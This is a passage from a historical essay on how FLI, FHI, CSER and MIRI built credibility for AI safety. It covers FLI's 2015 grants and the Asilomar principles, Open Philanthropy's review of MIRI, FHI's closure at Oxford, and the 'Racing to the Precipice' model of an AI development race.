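Open Philanthropy also helped select proposals. Its adviser Dario Amodei, who had argued with Yudkowsky in 2013, joined the review panel. According to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), he pressed for 11 proposals to reach the second round. Ten did, and four of those won grants.

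The grants that FLI listed in its annual report add up to about $6.7m, a little less than the total it announced.

| Recipients | Grants | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists at universities and institutes outside Cambridge | 19 | $3,374,721 |
| A joint FHI and CSER centre, led by Bostrom | 1 | $1,500,000 |
| Owain Evans of FHI | 1 | $227,212 |
| MIRI, including its AI Impacts project | 2 | $299,310 |
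| Computer scientists at Cambridge | 2 | $86,750 |
| Other research, such as economics, law and forecasting | 8 | $768,030 |
| Conferences and education | 4 | $448,807 |

University computer scientists got just over half of FLI's grant money, counting Paul Christiano, then at Berkeley, who had worked with MIRI. The largest grant went to the joint Oxford-Cambridge centre. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) put it at £1m, for policy and technical research, and said it was likely to make FHI the largest institute of its kind in the world. CSER received no grant of its own, and MIRI got about 4% of the total.

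FLI did not take sides between the institutes and their critics. Benja Fallenstein's project at MIRI aimed, among other things, to improve toy models of corrigible agents. Ramana Kumar at Cambridge wanted to program partial solutions to the Löbian obstacle that had until then existed only on paper. Bas Steunebrink, at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, thought this whole approach was mistaken. He argued that proofs about self-modifying AI rest on idealised assumptions and run into Löb's theorem. He proposed instead an AI that makes small, reversible changes to itself and keeps the ones that experience supports. His view was close to the one Steinhardt had defended against Yudkowsky.

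Many of the other projects addressed ordinary engineering questions that also mattered for more advanced systems. Manuela Veloso at Carnegie Mellon studied how an AI could explain its decisions. Tom Dietterich at Oregon State University wanted learning systems to detect situations their designers had not anticipated, a modest version of Yudkowsky's problem of context change. Christiano proposed that an AI should act as its human operator would have acted if involved, so that people could keep some control without approving every step.

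The grants also reached people who had not been at the conference. Only 13 of the 37 lead recipients appear in the photograph from Puerto Rico, though they received about half the money, mostly because one of them was Bostrom.

The grant competition had conflicts of interest. FLI relied heavily on Daniel Dewey, an FHI researcher, to help run a competition in which FHI won a share of the largest grant. Open Philanthropy disclosed his role and its own staff's ties to several applicants, but thought the panel had judged proposals on their quality.

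Open Philanthropy was more worried about the size of the grants. The organisers had told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and ten of the 32 project grants were below that figure, three of them by less than $2,000. Some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew between the rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that the small budgets were part of the reason, and that the withdrawals helped explain why the grants funded so little work on deep learning, the use of large neural networks that was then transforming the field.

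By April 2017 the grants had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers, and recipients had organised or taken part in 87 workshops. Open Philanthropy thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. It thought nine more were promising and would probably not have happened without the programme. It was less enthusiastic about eight grants to people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, because those recipients might well have done similar work anyway.

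It had also become more concerned that researchers might describe a project as AI safety and then do what they had already planned. Accepting work on near-term problems made it easy for computer scientists to join the field, but also let them join in name only.

### Asilomar, January 2017

Two years after Puerto Rico, from 5 to 8 January 2017, FLI held a second conference at Asilomar on the Californian coast. Biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on safety rules for genetic engineering, and the choice of venue suggested that FLI hoped AI researchers would do something similar. FHI sent representatives, and all three of CSER's founders gave talks or sat on panels, according to CSER (2017).

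This time FLI wanted a set of principles. It compiled a draft from existing reports on AI and society, and asked participants for comments before they arrived. At the conference, small groups discussed the draft and suggested new wording. The participants then voted on each principle, and FLI kept only the 23 that at least 90% of them supported.

The first five are about research, including its funding, and the next thirteen are about ethics and values, such as privacy and avoiding an arms race in autonomous weapons. The last five, which FLI called "longer-term issues", cover the possibility of superintelligence:

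| Principle | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Capability caution | Since there is no consensus, people should not make strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI |
| Importance | Society should plan for advanced AI with care and resources that match how much it could change life on Earth |
| Risks | Efforts to prevent AI risks, especially catastrophic or existential ones, should match their expected impact |
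| Recursive self-improvement | Strict safety and control measures should apply to AI that could rapidly improve or copy itself |
| Common good | People should develop superintelligence only for widely shared ideals and the benefit of all humanity |

The principles covered existential risk and Good's intelligence explosion, neither of which the open letter had mentioned. This was a real change in what a group of AI researchers and other experts would publicly support, though it doesn't mean that 90% of them expected an intelligence explosion. Someone who gave it a one in a million chance could accept strict controls on self-improving AI, because they would expect the controls never to apply. The principle on risks is even easier to accept, since it requires only efforts in proportion to the expected impact, which everyone can estimate for themselves.

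The 90% threshold encouraged this sort of wording. In a vote of 100 people, eleven objectors are enough to remove a principle, so each principle has to be acceptable to both worried and sceptical people. A lower threshold might have produced sharper principles that revealed more about what the majority believed. But FLI wanted to show agreement, and a list that a third of the participants had opposed would have been much less useful for that.

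### Did FLI change researchers' minds?

Conn contrasted the few researchers who thought about AI safety before the Puerto Rico conference with the near-unanimous signatures at its end, implying that the conference changed researchers' minds. The comparison is unfair because it covers the whole field before the conference but only a selected group afterwards.

Many of that group, including the staff of the four institutes, needed no persuading. Hassabis had spoken at FHI's conference in 2011, and Russell had written about the danger with Tegmark and Hawking in 2014. Years before FLI existed, Horvitz and Selman had chaired a panel on the long-term future of AI for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main professional society. FLI does not appear to have asked participants for their opinions before the conference, so nobody can say how many changed their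 minds.

The signatures show that thousands of people, including leaders of the field, would publicly support research on making AI safe and beneficial. If Karnofsky was right that embarrassment kept many researchers away from the subject, this public support mattered regardless of what the signatories privately believed. A young researcher who wanted to work on safety could now point to a letter signed by the heads of the big laboratories.

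The signatures on FLI's 2015 letter are weak evidence of how dangerous the signatories thought AI was. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, signed it. In 2023 he publicly rejected the premise of another FLI letter, which called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. He may not have changed his mind, since someone can support research on robust AI and still think fears of a takeover are nonsense.

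The survey of machine learning researchers released in 2017 fits this reading, since evidently many more respondents supported research on reducing AI's risks than thought the danger was high. Most thought an extremely bad outcome unlikely, but 48% wanted society to give that research more priority, and only 12% wanted less.

Researchers' later actions are better evidence of their interest in AI risk than their signatures. In February 2016 Dietterich gave his presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence on making AI robust. Later that year several of FLI's grant recipients spoke at a series of talks held in Berkeley by FHI and MIRI, which their field had mostly ignored. The speakers included Steunebrink, who had criticised MIRI's approach, and Michael Wellman, who studied the risks of trading algorithms.

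The nearly 300 applications that arrived in a few weeks are hard to interpret because FLI was offering money. Hundreds of researchers had probably become interested in safety, but the funding itself probably also drew applicants. FLI could afford only about one-fifteenth of the total requested, so most applicants were rejected. What they worked on next would be a much better test of their interest.

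Other causes contributed too. *Superintelligence* came out six months before the Puerto Rico conference, and Etopia News (2015), a personal blog, gave it part of the credit for the warnings by Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates. Deep learning had also progressed rapidly since 2012. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, and in March 2016, between FLI's two conferences, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players. Researchers who watched this progress might have taken advanced AI more seriously even without FLI. AlphaGo may have done as much as FLI to make participants at Asilomar willing to mention existential risk.

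Progress in AI can explain why researchers became more interested in its consequences, but not the particular form some of that interest took. An official at the National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's basic research, contacted Russell partly because of the open letter. Russell then argued that one of the foundation's calls for proposals should include language similar to FLI's. Open Philanthropy considered this an indirect benefit of FLI's grant programme, though it was unsure whether the official had been responding to the grants as well as the letter. It also suspected that FLI had influenced a military research programme on explainable AI, but had no specific evidence of this.

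FLI's influence on what researchers could say and get funding for is therefore much easier to trace than its influence on what they believed. FLI may not have needed to change their beliefs, because its grants paid for the same research whether or not the recipient feared superintelligence.

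## Did university prestige or outsider independence win more credibility?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) got AI researchers to listen by relying on the reputations of other AI researchers and of famous scientists such as Hawking. This worked quickly. About three years after FLI was founded, Tegmark wrote in the *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017) that it had helped the "beneficial-AI movement go mainstream". But FLI could publish only what these supporters were willing to sign.

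CSER, FHI and MIRI wanted to make more specific claims than FLI, and they had to give people other reasons to believe them. CSER had Cambridge's name behind it, and FHI had Oxford's. MIRI wasn't part of a university, so it put its arguments online, where anyone could check them.

### CSER and the name of Cambridge

Price told the University of Cambridge that no place was better suited to giving the subject "the prominence and academic respectability" it deserved. Two of the founders already had academic standing. Price held the Bertrand Russell chair in philosophy, and Rees had been Master of Trinity College and President of the Royal Society. Tallinn had no academic position, but Price was impressed that somebody from the software industry with "his feet so firmly on the ground" was worried about AI.

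The press covered the proposal for CSER when the university announced it in November 2012, even though the centre had no premises or long-term funding. Over the next nine months, Hawking, the statistician David Spiegelhalter, the geneticist George Church and the philosopher David Chalmers joined its advisers. A humanities research centre at Cambridge agreed to house it, and Tallinn paid for lectures, workshops and fundraising. Its acting manager, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, worked for FHI and gave CSER part of his time.

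CSER's main research programme did not begin until October 2015, with the Templeton grant, almost three years after the centre was announced. In January 2013 CSER and FHI had applied together to the European Research Council for a five-year programme, and the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta had joined the bid.

CSER therefore had a reputation before it had any research. Journalists and advisers were trusting Cambridge and CSER's founders. That was probably enough for the scientists in other fields and government officials it most wanted to reach. They weren't in a position to judge an argument about superintelligence, but they needed some assurance that a workshop on the subject would not embarrass them.

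In its strategy for the year, MIRI (2013) cited the coverage of CSER's launch as an example of "elite university prestige that MIRI cannot match", and gave this as a reason to leave more public outreach to Oxford and Cambridge.

### What Oxford's name cost FHI

FHI had a university's backing from the start, but it had funding for only three years, so it had to look like a normal research group. Sandberg recalls strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise as academic work, sometimes on less relevant topics "just to pay the bills". FHI also had to choose some researchers partly for their ability to produce work that its appointment panels understood, because those panels included faculty from outside FHI.

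FHI's output was very large for a director and three salaried researchers. Besides the 40 journal papers from November 2005 to July 2007, it produced 43 articles and book chapters, five books, and 20 reprints and translations, and it had another 32 papers in preparation. The staff member who had blamed restricted grants for FHI's lack of focus also worried that private donors would see the less relevant papers and decide not to give, although more private money would have made those papers unnecessary.

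By Sandberg's figures, 60% of FHI's funding between 2005 and 2016 came from the Martin School, 20% from the insurer Amlin and 20% from private donors. The Martin School gave £1.3m for 2006–2012 and another £1.2m for 2012–2014, while Amlin gave £0.9m for research on insurance models. These percentages can't be complete, since they add up to 100% without the EU's money for ENHANCE or FLI's 2015 grants. But they suggest that FHI's core funding came mainly from a school endowed by a rich futurist, and much less from the committees that usually fund philosophy. The school also wanted its institutes to show how their research could change the world, and it supported work with policymakers.

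FHI gained a good deal of credibility in return. Oxford University Press published Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014, and the institute counted over 1,000 media pieces about its research that year. Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, called the book the best thing he had seen on AI risk. In October 2015 Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee.

The reception of Bostrom's book is the closest thing to a test of how much prestige mattered, because MIRI had made much the same argument with little success. But Karnofsky thought Bostrom's version was clearer and more careful, and progress in deep learning was drawing attention to AI anyway. Oxford's name must have helped, but nobody can say how much of the book's success was due to it.

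### How FHI lost its place at Oxford

After *Superintelligence*, FHI no longer had to seek small grants. The European Research Council gave it €2m to study decisions under deep uncertainty, and Open Philanthropy gave it £1.6m in 2017 and £13.3m in 2018. The 2018 grant came from the largest donation in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty, to which FHI belonged.

FHI could not spend much of the money because the faculty had little capacity to process new appointments, and in 2020 the faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising. Before then, FHI's staff had needed to read and write 308 emails to get one small grant into its account, even after the funder and the university had both approved it. FHI's administrators named that amount of bureaucracy "the Oxford". In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining staff's contracts, and FHI closed the following April.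 Sandberg calls FHI's decline "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy".

Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* also includes complaints about FHI. The university reproved staff for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for travelling without risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty had to keep paying the bill. These complaints were trivial, but Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had helped to run both FHI and CSER, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". In 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who led FHI's programme for young researchers, wrote in his resignation letter to Bostrom that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of relations with the university.

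The university has said very little about why it closed FHI. It stated publicly that it regularly considers how best to organise its research, that it had decided to close FHI after doing so, and that it recognised FHI's important contribution. It answered Ough's detailed list of questions with the same statement, and the faculty's chair declined to be interviewed. Bostrom told Ough that the reason he was given was a lack of administrative capacity to manage FHI.

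A scandal had also damaged FHI by then. In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologised for a 1996 email in which he claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people. Oxford suspended him while it investigated, leaving FHI without its director for months. In August the university told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere. According to Bostrom, it also said that the email had nothing to do with FHI's closure, and Oxford has not contradicted him.

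Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, gave Ough a more basic explanation. He said philosophers valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". Ough points out that the Global Priorities Institute, which also studied large questions about the future, had outlived FHI in the same faculty, and that its work looked more like ordinary academic research. This suggests that the faculty's procedures alone did not make such an institute impossible.

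Open Philanthropy's money probably made the conflict worse. When FHI depended on grants and appointment panels, it had to produce work that philosophers respected. Once it had this money, it had much less reason to do so, but it still needed the faculty's permission to hire anybody or accept a donation. In 2020 it had to give up a plan to forecast the worldwide spread of Covid-19 because accepting a donor's money would have been too difficult administratively. At FHI's request, Open Philanthropy asked Oxford's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy, but FHI's staff said this was not well received.

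FHI's senior staff discussed joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the physics faculty or leaving the university altogether, but they were reluctant to lose the connection with Oxford. Bostrom later said that he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020. FHI had stayed because Oxford's name impressed people elsewhere, although the colleagues with authority over it seem not to have thought much of its work. CSER, which has a similar mission, has kept its place at Cambridge, so FHI's closure was not inevitable.

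### MIRI's readers and donors

MIRI had no faculty to satisfy. According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI was writing about alignment in depth in 2001, when very few others were paying attention to it. FHI's researchers were still working on human enhancement several years later.

MIRI first wrote for anyone who would read its work. Thousands of people found its short explanations of AI risk through its website, and each month it sent papers to dozens of people who had expressed interest. Yudkowsky's essays on LessWrong reached many more, and so did *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long work of fan fiction in which he taught his ideas about reasoning. MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) calls the story "a surprisingly effective outreach tool".

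The essays also helped MIRI find researchers. *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) reported that the people who had contributed most to MIRI's technical work had read Yudkowsky's LessWrong essays, which was partly why MIRI planned to publish them as a book. MIRI recruited largely from people who already knew the essays, which weakens this evidence. Still, MIRI found some researchers when no university department was training people for this work.

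Private donors provided nearly all of MIRI's funding. In 2014 it raised $1,237,557, about a fifth of it from the Thiel Foundation, including matching funds. The entrepreneur Jed McCaleb gave about $105,000 in the cryptocurrency Ripple. In 2013 he had given about $525,000 in a single donation, which let MIRI expand its research sooner than planned. So MIRI didn't need approval from grant committees, but it depended heavily on a few rich people who already agreed with it.

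People who did not already agree with MIRI wanted to know who else took it seriously. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), two years before his long critique, Karnofsky wrote that AI posed enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed off any discussion of them. MIRI and its supporters had persuaded him that the subject deserved attention, but he did not think MIRI was the organisation to deal with it or a good place to donate.

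He had felt unable to judge MIRI's arguments himself, so he treated its lack of endorsements as the most important fact about it. Writing for Open Philanthropy in 2016, he explained why he no longer reasoned this way. AI risk combined technical and social questions that did not belong to any branch of computer science, so there was no established group of experts whose lack of endorsement would be strong evidence against MIRI. He now thought that nobody had clearly put more thought into the subject than Bostrom and MIRI's staff. This is a good reason to discount the lack of endorsements for MIRI's general case, but a much weaker reason to discount it for MIRI's mathematics, which other mathematicians and computer scientists could judge.

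MIRI's turn to mathematics in 2013 was partly an attempt to win those people over. MIRI had struggled to interest academics in its strategy research because it relied on several assumptions they might not share, such as the orthogonality thesis. A mathematician could work on a clearly stated problem without accepting any of them. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, read and commented on one draft within hours of MIRI posting it online. Small workshops were also cheap, at about $5,000 each.

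By 2014 MIRI wanted some academic standing too. That year it released 14 technical papers and reports, talked to the University of California, Berkeley, about how researchers there could work with it, and began organising a decision theory conference with people at Cambridge. It had also heard that AI researchers who had encountered the arguments about AI risk through FHI, CSER, FLI or Stuart Russell were starting to ask what they could work on. MIRI hoped its technical agenda would be the answer.

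### Open Philanthropy's review

In 2016 Open Philanthropy examined MIRI's research agenda more thoroughly than any other funder is known to have. MIRI sent it five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered especially good. Four dealt with logical uncertainty, and one with programs that reason about programs like themselves. Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers read each of the written papers in detail. It also hired seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. Daniel Dewey, who had moved to Open Philanthropy from FHI, spent about 100 hours trying to understand why the research might make AI safer. Everyone involved on Open Philanthropy's side then met for a day to compare impressions.

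| Work | Outside reviewers | Reception |
|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | One | Technically impressive |
| *Optimal Predictors* (unfinished draft) | Two | Very mixed |
| *Inductive Coherence* | Two | Not an important result |
| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | Two | Not an important result |
| Logical induction (not yet written up) | None | Open Philanthropy remained uncertain |

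Overall, the reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy compared the whole set to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers generally did not think solving MIRI's research problems was crucial for safety, and they agreed the work was especially unlikely to help if somebody built transformative AI with deep learning within 20 years.

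The one paper that impressed its reviewer was also the most conventional. It had appeared at a specialist conference on proof software, and one of its two authors was Ramana Kumar, the Cambridge computer scientist who won an FLI grant. With only one paper and one reviewer, this may be a coincidence, but it fits the idea that academics find it easier to appreciate work that resembles their own.

The review had some weaknesses as a test. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff because it wanted to know what extra money would buy. The result MIRI was proudest of got no outside review, since MIRI had not written it up and wanted to keep it confidential. Three of the four advisers also had a history with MIRI. Steinhardt and Amodei had argued against its approach in 2013, while Christiano, the most optimistic of the four, had worked with it. Open Philanthropy thought Christiano might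 understand the problem better because he had considered it longest.

MIRI had also predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that was right, bad reviews were weak evidence against the work. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reviewer has an 80% chance of disliking the work if it is valuable and a 95% chance if it is not. Someone who initially thought it 50% likely to be valuable should lower that only to about 46% after one bad review. Several bad reviews would count for more, unless the reviewers all missed the same thing. But an organisation has a serious credibility problem if qualified people are unimpressed by its work even when it is good, whether or not the organisation is at fault.

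MIRI (2016) described the reviews as "generally negative" and most of the objections as reasonable, but argued that two of the disappointing papers had led directly to logical induction. In *MIRI update and fundraising case*, it attributed part of the disagreement to its pessimism about making advanced AI safe without methods that had a better theoretical basis than machine learning. Reviewers who did not share that pessimism had less reason to value the research.

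Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for a year, about a quarter of MIRI's budget. It had considered $1.5m a year, which would have paid for four to six more researchers, and thought a case could be made for giving nothing. Its reasons for giving had little to do with MIRI's papers. MIRI had described the alignment problem early, had encouraged other useful researchers, and thought about AI so differently from everyone else that it might notice dangers they missed. Ordinary funders were also unlikely to support it. Part of the money was thanks for the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review.

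Open Philanthropy also thought that MIRI's "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic" way of communicating had made many AI researchers more dismissive of alignment, or afraid that working on it would associate them with MIRI. If so, MIRI's independence also hurt the other institutes, which were trying to recruit the same researchers.

### Why the next grant was larger

A year later Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75m over three years, or $1.25m a year. The annual amount was two and a half times the first grant and was meant to cover about half of MIRI's budget. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute general support 2017* gives two main reasons. An outstanding machine learning researcher interested in AI safety had written a very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in the field by then, so it was less worried that a large grant would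 look like a strong endorsement of MIRI.

With the invented numbers above, one review could matter a good deal, though it seems a thin basis for such a change. A reviewer would have a 20% chance of liking valuable work and only a 5% chance of liking worthless work. One good review would then raise the estimated chance that the work is valuable from 50% to 80%, while a bad review would change it far less. Asking too many people is risky, because if ten reviewers read worthless work and each has a 5% chance of liking it, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will. Open Philanthropy had already looked, without success, for someone this well qualified who was equally excited about MIRI's research.

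The funder was still sceptical, given most of its advisers' opinions, and said only that the review strengthened the case that MIRI's work had some chance of being extremely valuable. Its second reason for the larger grant was unrelated to MIRI's research.

The reviewer's reputation was central to the decision. Open Philanthropy wanted someone whom both its advisers and the machine learning community considered outstanding. MIRI had produced logical induction outside the universities, but it needed an established researcher to vouch for it before its largest funder would pay for half its work.

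### Which audiences each strategy reached

University names most impressed people who had to decide quickly whether to pay attention, such as journalists, officials and scientists in other fields, and were less persuasive to people who knew the institution from the inside. An Oxford academic from another department told Ough that the philosophers "didn't have much regard" for FHI, though this was one person's impression.

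MIRI's approach worked best on people who would spend many hours reading and didn't mind where an argument came from. By early 2015, around 85 people had attended workshops run by local groups studying its research, and MIRI had grown from one full-time technical researcher to four. Its approach worked much less well on people who liked the arguments but wanted someone else to confirm them. Karnofsky had enjoyed the style of the community around MIRI from the beginning, but he suspected this was a weakness that led him to give too much weight to arguments made in language he found appealing.

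AI researchers were harder to convince than either of these groups, and they seem to have responded best to other AI researchers. Russell's agreement that alignment was a real problem impressed Karnofsky, and MIRI credited Russell's conversations at conferences with making his colleagues curious. FLI used the same advantage on a larger scale when it chose the organisers for its Puerto Rico conference. FHI did better than MIRI with AI researchers, partly because its staff published at AI conferences and worked with people at DeepMind.

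University prestige therefore won more credibility outside the field, and won it faster. But it mostly helped spread an argument that MIRI had spent years developing while few academics would engage with it. According to Ough, Yudkowsky's ideas entered academia when he published research with Bostrom, whom he had known since the 1990s, when both belonged to the same online group of futurists.

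## Why did governance research begin at Oxford and Cambridge and not at MIRI?

AI governance is the study of the rules, institutions and incentives under which people develop and use AI. By early 2018 FHI had a programme devoted to it and CSER's researchers were publishing on it, while MIRI did almost nothing in the area. However, MIRI's staff were writing about arms races and treaties eight years before FHI launched its programme, and one of them helped to write the model of an AI race that later researchers started from.

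### MIRI's early papers on strategy

Some writers had called for regulation to slow AI down and give people more time to make intelligent machines safe. Others replied that competition between countries would make regulation fail, just as efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons had failed. Carl Shulman's *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009) considered how far the comparison with nuclear weapons holds. Shulman worked at MIRI and continued the project with Stuart Armstrong, who joined FHI in 2011.

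Shulman and Armstrong (2011) thought the prize in an AI race could be much larger than in the nuclear one. The United States tested its first nuclear bomb in 1945, four years before the Soviet Union, but that lead did not give it lasting control of the world. A country that started an intelligence explosion a few months before its rivals, however, might pass through many generations of technology before they caught up. It might then be able to disarm even a rival with nuclear weapons. A government that believed this would have a strong reason to hurry.

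Hurrying to build AI would be dangerous because an accident could kill everybody, while the benefits of finishing first would go mainly to the winner. For example, giving an AI more computing power would speed up its work, but people could no longer follow what it was doing. Shulman and Armstrong thought the countries most optimistic or careless about the risk were the most likely to take the lead.

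They thought countries would gain more from a treaty on AI than from one on nuclear weapons, but would find it harder to enforce. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large, specialised equipment. AI research, as they saw it, required only skilled people and computers, so inspectors would have to watch scientists and machines throughout every country that signed. A country that secretly broke the treaty might also become too powerful to punish. An outright ban would be harder still, because the expected benefits of AI were so large. They wrote that a ban would seem to require strong evidence of very high near-term risks.

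In 2012 Muehlhauser began *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a series of posts on LessWrong about what people should do if AI could lead either to extinction or to something like utopia. The March instalments covered the history of the subject, including a timeline of early ideas. He planned to compare ways of improving the odds of a good outcome next, such as raising awareness, forming a team to build Friendly AI, and speeding up safer technologies relative to dangerous ones.

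### Why MIRI left the subject to others

MIRI felt able to leave strategy research to FHI and other groups when it turned to mathematics in 2013. Yudkowsky's low opinion of governments helps explain why MIRI didn't try harder to influence them.

In the 2013 conversation that MIRI published, Yudkowsky ranked several dangers from easiest to hardest to understand: asteroids, global warming, engineered viruses, nanotechnology and unfriendly AI. He thought governments could understand the first three but not the last two. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard got Einstein to write to President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb, and Roosevelt acted. Yudkowsky doubted that a president in 2013 would respond to such a letter.

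Karnofsky replied that it isn't very hard to get powerful people's support once they hear that a technology has military implications. He also pointed to dangerous technologies that governments had taken control of. Amodei said he believed DARPA, the American military research agency, had once declined to fund synthetic biology because of safety worries. None of these examples involved a danger as unfamiliar as superintelligence, but they suggest that Yudkowsky drew his line in the wrong place, or at least too confidently.

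His expectations about how AI would develop also mattered. He said he would be much more optimistic if he expected a series of gradually worsening AI disasters that people could plot on a chart. Governments often regulate a technology after accidents, and if AI went from harmless to uncontrollable in a single jump, there would be no earlier accidents to learn from. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because Bostrom also took a sudden jump seriously and still worked on policy.

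Policy would matter even if MIRI found a way to build a safe AI, because companies might well not use the method. If it added a year to a project, a company six months ahead of its nearest rival would lose the race by using it. Sandberg recalls that FHI's researchers increasingly saw this as a separate problem, which would remain even if somebody solved the technical one.

MIRI had a partial answer, since Yudkowsky was counting on a project that had cared about safety from the beginning. But Shulman had already pointed out that such a project is likely to be slower than a careless one, so somebody would still have to give it enough time. The objection also applies in reverse, because a law that requires AI to be safe is not much use if nobody knows how to make it safe.

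### A model of the race

Shulman and Armstrong had promised a mathematical model of the race in their full paper. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an FHI technical report, presented one. MIRI says Shulman contributed to it while he was a MIRI research fellow. So the best-known early piece of governance research from Oxford was partly MIRI's work.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions make no difference, because the first AI determines the outcome.

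A team that abandons all its precautions adds 1 to its score. If μ is 10, that is small compared with the differences in skill between teams. If μ is 0.5, a completely reckless team will beat any completely careful one, however skilled.

The last parameter is enmity, e. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

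The simplest case is one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All the teams then choose the same level of safety. Suppose one of them considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team, and losing to an equally careful rival is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se. The expected gain is therefore εse/μ.
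- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.

At the equilibrium these are equal, so s = μ/(en). The probability of disaster is then

1 − μ/(en)

if μ is less than en. Otherwise every team takes full precautions and there is no risk.

With maximum enmity and μ = 1, the probability of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. If the enmity between two teams falls from 1 to 0.5, the probability drops to zero.

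Armstrong and his co-authors then asked what happens when the teams know more. If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), or 1 if that is lower, so weak teams take more risks. If everybody knows everybody's capability, the best team wins, but its safety depends on its lead over the second team. With a lead of Δ it chooses Δ/e, again up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues plotted the results as curves, and their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

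| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the first row, ignorance makes the race completely safe, while full information leads to disaster about two times in five. A team that knows nothing has to choose its safety level for the average situation, in which cutting corners isn't worth the risk. But if a team knows it is only just ahead, it also knows exactly how much safety it must give up to stay there. With a lead of 0.1 and maximum enmity, it takes a 90% risk of disaster.

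In the model, the risk is always lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. But if teams already know their own, learning their rivals' doesn't always raise the risk. In the last row, it lowers the risk from 56% to 42%. Adding more teams usually increases the risk, but not always. When each team knows only its own capability, enmity is 0.5 and μ is 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. This is because only weak teams gamble under these conditions, and five teams are less likely than two to all be weak.

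These percentages aren't forecasts, since nobody can measure μ or e for a real race. The model also gives every team the same enmity and assumes they all know how dangerous it is to cut corners. In practice, a team might cut corners because it underestimates the risk, which was one of the worries in the 2011 abstract.

In 2013, Armstrong and his co-authors thought it was nearly true that teams didn't know their own capability, because researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard it would be to build AI. This is less true now that companies publish their systems' scores on the same tests.

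The finding about information is also hard to turn into advice. Secrecy lowers the risk directly, but "Racing to the Precipice" notes that it can get in the way of building trust, which lowers enmity. A treaty would need inspections, which give rivals information. More straightforwardly, the paper suggests that rival teams merge or share technology, and that researchers favour approaches to AI in which cutting corners gains little. Following this advice would mostly take diplomacy and funding decisions, which were outside MIRI's new research programme.

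### How Oxford built a research programme

FHI was already advising governments about other technologies. In 2014 Ord and his colleague Nick Beckstead wrote about existential risk for the annual report of the British government's chief scientific adviser. The Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre, FHI's joint centre with Cambridge, began work in 2016 with funding from FLI.

Around the same time, Bostrom considered whether AI developers should share their work, as OpenAI had promised to do when it was founded in December 2015. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), he argued that sharing would mostly be good in the short term, because useful techniques would spread faster and more people could use them. He was much less sure about the long term, when developers might be close to superintelligence.

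Bostrom worried mainly that openness would make the race closer. A developer with a six-month lead can spend almost six months on extra precautions and still finish first. If its rivals can copy every advance within a week, it has only a week for those precautions. In the race model, too, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. But openness also makes it less likely that a small group will keep the benefits of AI for itself.

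Bostrom therefore treated different kinds of openness separately. Sharing safety techniques seemed good to him, and so did revealing a project's goals and plans, because outsiders could then object. He thought sharing code and scientific insights was more dangerous. The argument depends on how much of its lead the front-runner would use for safety work. If it would use the extra months to make its system more powerful instead, a close race does much less harm.

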